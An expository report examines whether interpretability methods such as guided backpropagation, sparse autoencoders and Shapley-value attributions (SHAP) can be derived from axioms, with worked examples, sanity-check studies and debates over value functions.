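# Whether interpretability methods can be derived from a unifying theory

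## What it would mean to derive an interpretability method

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to people. Most modern models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units. An automatic training process sets the network's parameters, or weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they usually do not know what that procedure is. An interpretability method is a procedure that either produces an account of a model's behaviour or internals that people can use, or builds a model for which such an account exists. People want these accounts so that they can find errors, check a lending model for discrimination, or learn about the world from a model that predicts it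 well.

Most interpretability methods started as ideas that seemed sensible to the people who proposed them. Some researchers have tried to do better by deducing methods from axioms, definitions or general principles. Whether they have succeeded depends on what such a deduction would have to show.

### The main kinds of method

Input attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. For a loan application, income might get a positive number and existing debt a negative one. For images, researchers usually display the numbers as a heat map, known as a saliency map.

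Other methods examine the network's internal activations, which are the values its units take on a particular input. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations to predict some concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this gap between correlation and cause among the field's unsolved problems.

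A probe needs a concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to find the concepts as well. The motivation is that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks store more concepts than they have units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network whose first layer turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z, and whose second layer rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. In a common form, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and the second term pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable concept. Sharkey and colleagues described this family in 2025 as the most popular of its type, but also as computationally demanding and lossy. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder whose z had 16 million entries, the model's performance fell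 to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Researchers use circuit analysis to find which components of a network together produce a given behaviour, and how information passes between them. They typically switch a component off, or replace its activation with one from another input, and see how the output changes.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they apply to an already trained model. The alternative is to build the model around human concepts from the start. For example, a concept bottleneck model for identifying birds first predicts named properties such as wing colour and beak shape, then computes the species from those predictions alone. A user can read and correct the intermediate predictions.

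### Guided backpropagation, a case from the 2010s

Heuristic design means choosing a method because it seems sensible or its outputs look plausible, without deducing it from stated premises. Guided backpropagation, an attribution method for image classifiers, is a good example because its rule is short and the problems later found with it are well documented.

The method modifies the gradient. The gradient of an output score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly, and a computer obtains it by backpropagation, working from the output back to the input one layer at a time. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. On the way back, ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive on the forward pass. An earlier visualisation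 technique, the deconvnet, ignores the forward input and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed to require both. With f for the forward input and R for the signal arriving from the layer above, guided backpropagation passes down

R′ = 1[f > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R,

where each bracketed term is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four invented units show how the rules differ:

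| Forward input f | Signal R from above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues argued that the rule should block negative signals because they come from neurons that lower the activation being pictured. They noted that the result is not a true gradient. They were mainly studying a simplified network architecture. The deconvnet failed to give recognisable pictures for its higher layers, and they wanted a technique that worked there. Their evidence for the new rule was a visual comparison, in which its pictures were plainly sharper.

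The saliency maps had crisp outlines that followed the animal or object in the photograph, which made the network appear to be attending to the right thing. An edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, also draws crisp outlines, without using a trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the two and found them strikingly similar. They then devised two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what it is supposed to explain.

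The model randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps from before and after. One version randomised the layers cumulatively from the output layer down until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps on Inception v3, a large image classifier. Another randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. The data randomisation test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

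The plain gradient changed substantially under both tests. Guided backpropagation did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. With shuffled labels, its maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the handwritten digit as relevant, and an analyst could easily have taken them for sound explanations. Integrated gradients, a method based on axioms, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, but the signs of the individual attributions were scrambled almost at once.

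Theoretical work supported the same conclusion. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partially recovers the input image, a process unrelated to the network's decisions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that seven, including guided backpropagation, ignore the parameters of the later layers.

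Yona and Greenfeld (2021) then criticized the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They observed that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a map from a random network may correctly highlight the digit. They built tasks where trained and untrained networks should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for the two networks, and for the trained one it highlighted the espresso. This is compatible with Sixt and colleagues' finding, because Yona and Greenfeld chose their tasks to make the early layers differ, and the method does respond to those layers.

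Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a common index of similarity between two maps A and B contains the factor (2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a constant. Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, so a map made of noise gets an excellent score on a check that rewards dissimilarity. Second, a faithful map cannot change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. Suppose the network is g(φ(x)), with φ for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ does not respond to some pixel, no choice of g can make the whole network respond to it, so a faithful map must give that pixel zero both before and after g is randomised. In a separate test, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured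 the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

These objections weaken the test as a way of ranking methods. They are less effective as a defence of guided backpropagation against the original finding, because the deduction about g and φ covers only partial randomisation, and the maps persisted even when every layer was randomised. Researchers still run the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic while acknowledging its shortcomings, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but insufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

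The rule used in 2014 was less of a problem than the lack of any statement of what the map should report. Without one, nobody could work out from the formula whether blocking negative signals was a defect. That had to wait for experiments four years later, which relied on intuitions of their own. The idea that a map should change when the model changes is hard to dispute. But how much it should change, on which task and by what measure were matters of judgement, and critics challenged those judgements. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) was still offering a new account of why such maps behave as they do, and complained that earlier theories could describe known behaviour but not predict any.

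### The complaint about missing theory

Concern about this way of working predates the randomisation test. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" and acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation was still out of reach. They found that some researchers showed a system was useful in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable, while others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then optimised within that class. Both approaches rely on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it." Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some value in this, since people are the right judges of what people understand. But neither approach gives researchers a way to decide, for example, whether a model that uses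 few features is more interpretable than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too much on intuition, and that attractive pictures made this worse by making people feel they understood, whether or not the pictures were accurate. One of their two case studies was saliency maps. Gradient-based methods naturally bring out edges, which people naturally notice, so the maps match human expectations regardless of what the model does. Leavitt and Morcos also cited experiments in which saliency maps gave people little or no help in predicting what a network would do. The other case study was explaining a network through single neurons that respond to one class of image. In earlier experiments, Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks to avoid such neurons and found that performance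 hardly suffered and sometimes improved.

To get better evidence, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a hierarchy of evaluations, from experts doing their real work, through lay people doing simplified tasks, to formal proxies with no people involved. Leavitt and Morcos called for falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative measures and controlled user studies. Such experiments can expose a bad method, as those of Adebayo and colleagues did, but they don't show which method to build next. A theory from which methods could be derived would show this, but in June 2026 Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues complained in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the field still had none.

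The newer methods have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders reward sparsity because sparse descriptions seem easier to understand, but according to Sharkey and colleagues, that link breaks down when the optimisation is strong enough. The field also lacks a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the thing these autoencoders are meant to find. The same review gives the best argument for not worrying too much, which is that confused concepts can be useful in practice and research can advance before its foundations are in place. That is a fair defence of heuristic design as a way to make progress, but it gives users no reason to trust one heuristic over another.

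### Heuristic design, unification and derivation

Three activities can all look like theory, since all of them produce formulas.

SmoothGrad, another saliency method, is an example of heuristic design. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a map for each copy, and averages the maps to get a cleaner one. The formula is precise, but it isn't derived from any premise about explanation, and it doesn't determine how much noise to add.

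Unification means writing several existing methods as cases of one formula. For example, the attribution methods ε-LRP and DeepLift have different procedures and motivations, but both equal the gradient multiplied by the input for ReLU networks without additive constants when the reference input is zero. Adebayo and colleagues credit this result to Ancona and co-workers. Comparing the two methods on such a network is uninformative because they give the same attributions. But the equivalence doesn't give a reason to use the product of gradient and input. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input tends to dominate this product, so both methods share that weakness on these networks.

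A derivation is an argument from stated premises to a method, such that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the method. Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ at the point (2, 1), where the output is 4, and let the baseline, the reference input against which an attribution is measured, be (0, 0). Suppose that attributions must meet three demands:

- Completeness: they sum to the output minus its value at the baseline.
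- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- The dummy axiom: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.

Linearity lets us treat the models x₁ and x₂ separately. In the model x₁, the second feature never matters, so it gets zero, and by completeness the first feature gets the full value of 2. By the same reasoning, the second feature gets 1 in the model x₂. Weighting these by 3 and −2 gives 6 and −2, the only attributions that meet all the conditions. They sum to 4, as completeness requires.

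The plain gradient of this model is (3, −2), which sums to 1 and so violates completeness. Whether this is a flaw depends on what kind of statement completeness is.

An axiom can be a factual claim that experiments can test. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rest on the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version of this assumption, that every concept is represented this way, is false for some models. If a factual axiom is false, everything deduced from it loses its support.

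An axiom can also express a preference about what a method should do. Leavitt and Morcos require that two networks with identical outputs receive identical saliency maps. This requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, but wrong for circuit analysis, whose purpose is to distinguish mechanisms that may produce the same outputs. No experiment could refute either preference, and a method deduced from one of them is justified only for people who share it.

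An axiom can also lay down a convention. For example, it could require attributions to sum to the difference between the output and a reference value, or to 100 per cent after rescaling. Agreeing on a convention is convenient, as it is with units of temperature. But a theorem showing that only one method fits the convention doesn't show that the other methods are wrong about the model.

Theorems in this field often establish that only one method satisfies certain axioms, but the statement of the theorem doesn't show whether those axioms are facts, wishes or conventions. Barbiero and colleagues compare the situation to geometry, where different postulates give different but internally consistent systems. The comparison is apt, and it is a mild problem for anyone hoping for a single theory, because consistency alone doesn't determine which axioms to use in practice.

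### Five conditions for a derivation

The five conditions below measure how far deduction has replaced judgement in the choice of a method. They are specific to this report, and the field has not adopted them as a standard. A method that fails them can still be worth using.

1. The premises need a justification that does not depend on the method they lead to. Otherwise derivation is too easy. Take as an axiom that no negative signal may pass backwards through a ReLU, add the ordinary rule for backpropagation, and guided backpropagation follows in one line. All the judgement that went into the method in 2014 would still be there, under the name of an axiom.

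2. The deduction must be valid for the models to which people apply the method. A proof with a gap needs somebody's judgement to fill it. So does a sound proof used outside its assumptions. The equivalence of ε-LRP and DeepLift, for instance, holds for networks without additive constants, and most networks in use have them.

3. The argument must leave no unacknowledged free choices, a free choice being something that the method needs and the theory does not fix. In the worked example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the attributions from 6 and −2 to 3 and 0, and all three axioms still hold. A theory may leave the baseline open, provided it does so openly. It has then derived a family of methods, and the user picks the member. If the choice goes unmentioned, the user takes a default setting for a theorem.

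4. The output must be fit for its claimed use. With the baseline at (1, 1) the second feature gets zero, yet raising that feature by one lowers the model's output by 2. Somebody who reads the zero as "changing this makes no difference" has a correctly derived number and a false belief. A derivation that stops at the formula leaves the step from the number to the decision to the reader's intuition, and that is the step where saliency maps misled people.

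5. The computation must be feasible. Some derived attributions, the Shapley value from game theory among them, need the model's output for every subset of the features in the general case. For 30 features that is already more than a billion subsets. In practice people then run an approximation, and somebody has to decide how to sample the subsets and when to stop. If the derivation does not cover those decisions, the method that people actually use is again partly a heuristic one.

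## Shapley values as a unique rule for dividing credit

The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ was easy to explain because each feature contributed separately. When features interact, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom no longer determine how to divide the credit. The model x₁x₂ goes from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the point (1, 1), but changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and the three axioms allow any split of the 1 between the two features. Business partners who earn more together than apart face the same problem when they divide their earnings. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved it in 1953 by adding one more axiom. His theorem later became the foundation of SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution tools.

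### The theorem and its proof

A cooperative game is a set N of players with a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each group S of players could earn without the others. An empty group earns nothing. The problem is how to divide v(N), the amount all the players earn together. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, notes that Shapley originally assumed that groups never lose by merging, and that later work relaxed this assumption. Applying the theory to models requires the relaxed version, because features often work against each other.

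Shapley's rule lets the players arrive one at a time, credits each with the change in value on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. With n players, player i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, evaluated at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), a feature inside the group keeps its value of 1 and a feature outside it takes the baseline value of 0. The model's output is 0 for the empty group, 3 for x₁ alone, 1 for x₂ alone and 6 for both. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output by 3, and x₂ then raises it by another 3. If x₂ is added first, it raises the output by 1, and x₁ then raises it by 5. Averaging the two orders gives x₁ an attribution of 4 and x₂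 an attribution of 2.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Three are completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, applied to games and players instead of models and features. Completeness now requires the shares to sum to v(N). The fourth axiom, symmetry, requires two players to get equal shares if they add the same amount to every group containing neither of them.

The proof splits a game into elementary games, one for each non-empty group T of players. The elementary game for T assigns a value of 1 to any group containing all of T and 0 to every other group. The axioms determine every player's share in this game. Players outside T never change a group's value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom gives them equal shares, and by completeness each share is 1/|T|.

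Every game is a weighted sum of elementary games in exactly one way. The weight of a single player is that player's own value, and the weight of a larger group T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside it. Linearity then fixes the shares in the whole game. Checking that Shapley's formula obeys all four axioms is routine and completes the proof.

In the example, the weights are 3 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 for the pair. That 2 is the interaction, the part of the output that arises only when both features are present. The symmetry axiom requires an equal split of the interaction, which again gives x₁ a value of 3 + 1 = 4 and x₂ a value of 1 + 1 = 2.

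### From games to models

According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using them to explain model predictions in 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then connected them to methods that had nothing to do with game theory. They treated an explanation as a small model in its own right:

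g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing. Six existing methods, including DeepLIFT and one called LIME, turned out to produce explanations of this form. So far this is only unification. Lundberg and Lee went further by asking for three properties:

- Local accuracy, another name for completeness: with every feature present, g gives the model's actual output.
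- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of the others, the feature's attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that only Shapley values have all three properties. It relies on a 1985 proof by H. Peyton Young, who used a condition like consistency in place of linearity and the dummy axiom. Young also assumed symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant.

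*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that claim is wrong by giving a simple alternative. The alternative rule fixes one order of arrival for all models and credits each feature with what it adds in that order. In the example above, always starting with x₁ gives attributions of 3 and 3. These sum to 6, and a feature that adds more in every combination also adds more in this order, so the rule has all three properties without giving Shapley values. Restoring the symmetry axiom, which few people would object to, repairs the theorem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still repeated the three-property version in July 2026.

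The theorem had a practical consequence for LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME creates variants of the input with some features removed, runs the model on them, and fits g to the outputs by weighted linear regression. Variants close to the original count for more. Its designers chose the weights, the measure of error and a penalty on complicated explanations by judgement. Lundberg and Lee worked out which choices would yield Shapley values. The answer is a squared error, no penalty, and a weight for each variant with s of the M features present of

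(M − 1) / [(M choose s) · s · (M − s)].

They called the method KernelSHAP. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a variant with one feature present, 1/8 with two and 1/4 with three. The weight is infinite when all or none are present, which forces g to match the model in those two cases. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, the regression therefore minimises ½(3 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 6, which gives φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = 2. If all four variants had equal weight instead, the best fit would be −0.5 + 4z₁ + 2z₂, which predicts 5.5 when both features are present, although the model outputs 6. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that Charnes and co-workers had published an equivalent least-squares result in econometrics in 1988.

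Anyone who accepts the axioms and wants to use LIME's regression must use KernelSHAP's weights rather than choose their own. But exact regression needs every combination of features, so in practice the program samples some of them. The theorem doesn't determine how many to sample. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for images of handwritten digits.

Other shortcuts violate the axioms. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed for neural networks, applies Shapley values layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi considered the product x₁x₂x₃ with every feature at 1 and a baseline of zeros, where the Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, Deep SHAP gives them 1/4 each and gives x₃ 1/2. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, then x₁ gets the 1/2, even though the function is the same.

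### The choice of value function

Shapley's theorem applies to a game with a given value function, and a model doesn't come with one. Defining one requires specifying what the model would output if only some features were known. Most models can't run with features missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in their place.

Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, which is called the conditional value function. It is hard to compute, so they approximated it by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones, which gives the marginal value function. An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how different the two can be. The model is f = x₁. Both features are either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. At the point (1, 1),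 the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional value functions differ only in the third row. If we know that x₂ is 1, we can infer that x₁ is 1 too, and the conditional value function includes that inference. The marginal Shapley values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional Shapley values are 0.25 each, although the model never uses x₂.

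Both results are correct Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms for their respective games. Lundberg and Lee stated their theorem for a given way of handling missing features, but then described it as a strong incentive for all additive methods to adopt SHAP values. That doesn't follow, because SHAP values also depend on a particular value function, which the theorem does not determine.

Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the variety of value functions in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They objected to conditioning mainly because it breaks the dummy axiom for the model, as the example shows. Someone checking a model for discrimination could see a large attribution for a protected characteristic and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the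 conditional method gave those seven non-zero attributions.

They also showed that conditioning on raw data can give every feature the same attribution, whatever the model. Suppose a patient's value for every feature is unique in the dataset. Once any one feature is known, the only matching record is the patient's own, so the feature added first gets all the credit. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over the orders gives them all equal credit. Treating nearby values as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close values must be to count as a match.

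The claim that conditioning also breaks linearity is less convincing. The supporting example splits a model into y² and x, and explains each part as a function of one feature only. If both parts are treated as functions of x and y, the attributions add up as linearity requires.

As an alternative, Sundararajan and Najmi proposed Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with values from a fixed baseline, as in the first example above. With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, so they added two more. One requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The other requires that if a model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature does not lower its attribution. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms make Baseline Shapley unique. The user still has to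 choose the baseline, but Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in this. For a rejected loan applicant, setting the baseline age to the applicant's own age keeps age out of the explanation, leaving only things the applicant could change.

Janzing and colleagues used a causal argument to arrive at the marginal value function. They distinguished a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the program. The actual features may influence each other, but the output depends only on the numbers entered. To find the effect of one number, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Setting x₂ to 1 in this way gives no information about x₁. The expected output after such an intervention is the marginal value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation should have been their definition, and Janzing and colleagues warned against "improving" SHAP by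 estimating the conditional version more accurately.

Several researchers have done so anyway, and they have a serious argument. Drawing features independently produces combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0 in the example. *shapr* argues that a model's output on such inputs has little practical meaning, since training never covered them. The models x₁ and x₂ agree on every input that can occur, so no real prediction could distinguish them. The marginal method nevertheless gives the two features 0.5 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 0.5 for the second, while the conditional method gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both. People who care what the program would do with any input will see a real difference in the marginal results, while those who care only about its behaviour on real cases will see an artefact.

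*InstaSHAP* (2025) takes the second view and criticises the baseline and marginal methods for overemphasising the model's algebraic form. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only conditioning is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That is a good reason to condition when we want to know what to expect after learning a fact, but it doesn't apply when we want to know what happens if somebody changes an input. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the marginal one, so the disagreement continues.

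Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, proposed a compromise in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They argued that the marginal version suits questions about a particular model, while the conditional version suits questions about the world that the data describe.

For the first kind of question, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set them to their averages one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its mean, which is exactly how much the output drops when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment illustrates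 what the marginal version measures, but it isn't independent evidence that applicants need that measure.

For the second kind, they used gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also credited genes that the model had left out. But marginal values worked about as well with a different linear model, which spreads its coefficients across correlated genes. So researchers can deal with correlation either in the explanation or in the model.

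Each user must still choose a version based on the question they want to answer. The conditional version also requires choosing how to estimate the true conditional distribution, which nobody knows. Researchers have used normal distributions, neural networks and averages over similar records, among other approaches. There are also more than two versions to choose from. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses known causal relations between the actual features, so that setting one feature also changes the features it influences in the world. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, considers none of the usual options more broadly applicable than the others and proposes replacements that carry as little information about the output as possible.

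### The axioms as premises

Even when people agree on a value function, they still have to justify the axioms. Completeness is largely a convention, and Sundararajan and Najmi call it part of the framing of the problem. Someone who wants to know which single change would reverse a decision does not need attributions that sum to a particular total.

The dummy axiom is compelling for questions about a model. Chen and colleagues reject it as a general requirement, though, because a biologist may want to credit a gene that the model doesn't use. They also found that crediting unused features can help in checking for bias. In a study of mortality among 25,535 people, they left body mass index out of the model, but conditional values still gave it credit because it correlated with features that were included. Conditional values could likewise reveal that a lender's model relies on substitutes for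 a characteristic it excludes. Credit for an unused feature, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as a false alarm, can therefore be useful if the reader knows which value function produced it.

Whether Shapley values violate the symmetry axiom can depend on whether the axiom is applied to the model or to the game. In the model x₁ + x₂, suppose that the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ equals 2 with probability p and x₂ equals 2 with probability q, their Shapley values at (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi consider unequal attributions a violation here, because the model is symmetric in the two features and both have the same value. Janzing and colleagues disagree, because if x₁ is nearly always 2, then its being 2 explains little of why this output is above average. The game is not symmetric even though the model is, so the theorem holds. They disagree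 about whether an attribution should depend on how common a feature's value is.

Linearity has the weakest independent support. It is natural for dividing money, since a partner in two separate businesses should receive the sum of what each one pays. For models, Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution imposes a linear description on a function, so it should preserve any linear structure the function already has. This helps with a model that averages many decision trees, because its explanation is then the average of the trees' explanations. But many classifiers can output either a probability or its log-odds, and the Shapley values for one are not a rescaling of those for the other. Linearity doesn't determine which one to explain. Young's proof assumes consistency instead of linearity, so doubts about linearity don't necessarily undermine the formula.

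The additive form of the explanation raises a related doubt. The model 4x₁ + 2x₂ has the same attributions at (1, 1) as 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, so a reader who sees only 4 and 2 can't tell whether the features interact. There are also more general limits on what complete and linear methods can reveal. According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues (2020) regarded the existence of two rival value functions as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley attributions. The truce was partly a reply to them.

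Lundberg and Lee also offered some empirical evidence for the axioms. They asked people recruited online to divide credit in two short stories. In one, three men earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The scores were 5, 4 and 0, and the prize was $5, so the Shapley values are $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, which suggests that the axioms capture a common sense of fairness. But both stories made it obvious what the absence of a player or a symptom meant, so the experiment did not test how absence should be defined, which is the choice researchers disagree about.

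### An irrelevant feature with all the credit

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and co-workers have published a series of models for which SHAP ranks features in what they consider plainly the wrong order. One case in Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, is small enough to check by hand. The model has two features and these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
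|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the output of 1 at the point (1, 1). The output is 1 for any value of x₂ as long as x₁ is 1, but it changes if x₁ becomes 0. So x₁ alone determines this prediction, and x₂ is irrelevant to it.

If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x₁ = 1 is known, 1.25 when only x₂ = 1 is known, and 1 when both are known. Revealing x₁ raises the average by 0.25 if it is revealed first and lowers it by 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0. Revealing x₂ raises the average by 0.5 if it is revealed first and leaves it unchanged if it is revealed second, so x₂, the irrelevant feature, has a Shapley value of 0.25 and gets all the credit.

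Marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal here because the features are independent, so the dispute over which to use makes no difference. A fixed baseline does not reliably avoid the problem either. With the baseline at (0, 0), x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 1. The problem is also not limited to tiny tables of values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a three-feature classifier in which the one relevant feature gets 0 and the two irrelevant ones get about 0.08 and −0.5, as well as continuous models with the same fault.

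The arithmetic is correct, but a defender of SHAP could reply that x₂ is not a dummy, because it matters a great deal when x₁ is 0. The Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output, and learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. On this reading, 0.25 is a correct answer to a question about expectations over all inputs, while the critics were asking about this one input.

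That defence keeps the formula but gives up its usual interpretation. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that, ever since Štrumbelj and Kononenko's paper, a score of zero has been supposed to mean that the feature makes no contribution. Here the zero comes from two contributions that cancel. A user who concludes that x₁ did not matter is wrong, because x₁ settled the prediction. The deduction is valid, but its output isn't suitable for judging whether a feature mattered.

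### A value function from logic

Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that the fault lies in using expected outputs as the value function, not in Shapley's theorem, and that a better value function would make Shapley values trustworthy. They propose that v(S) should be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. This connects attribution with minimal sufficient sets of features, a separate approach to explanation. In the example, the value is 1 for any group containing x₁ and 0 for any other, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

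They justify the choice by three properties that a value function for explanations should have. The main one is that a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The second is that it should matter only which predictions are equal and which differ, not how large they are. The third is that the method should work for categories that cannot be meaningfully averaged, such as animal species. The logical value function has all three. But someone who does not already think of explanation in terms of guarantees has little reason to accept the first property, which rules out expected values almost by definition.

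The new scores also leave out information that SHAP provides. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They sum to 1 rather than to a difference in output. A group of features that determines the prediction for 99 per cent of inputs gets a value of zero, the same as a group with no effect. For numerical outputs, the user must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

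For complex models, checking a guarantee over every possible input takes too long. The researchers' program, nuSHAP, can instead check it against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This weakens the guarantee and brings back the problem Sundararajan and Najmi found with sparse data. If each of a patient's values is unique in the sample, any one feature matches only that patient and trivially "guarantees" the prediction, so all features get equal credit. Grouping similar values avoids this, but someone has to choose the groups.

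Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a collection of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two programs' average agreement about the most important features was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on another simple one, but only 0.05 to 0.53 on the other tabular datasets and 0.00 on the digits. They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, which is fair for the digits but too strong for the iris data. Low agreement shows that the choice of value function matters on ordinary data as well as in constructed examples, but it can't show which program is right, since the two measure different things.

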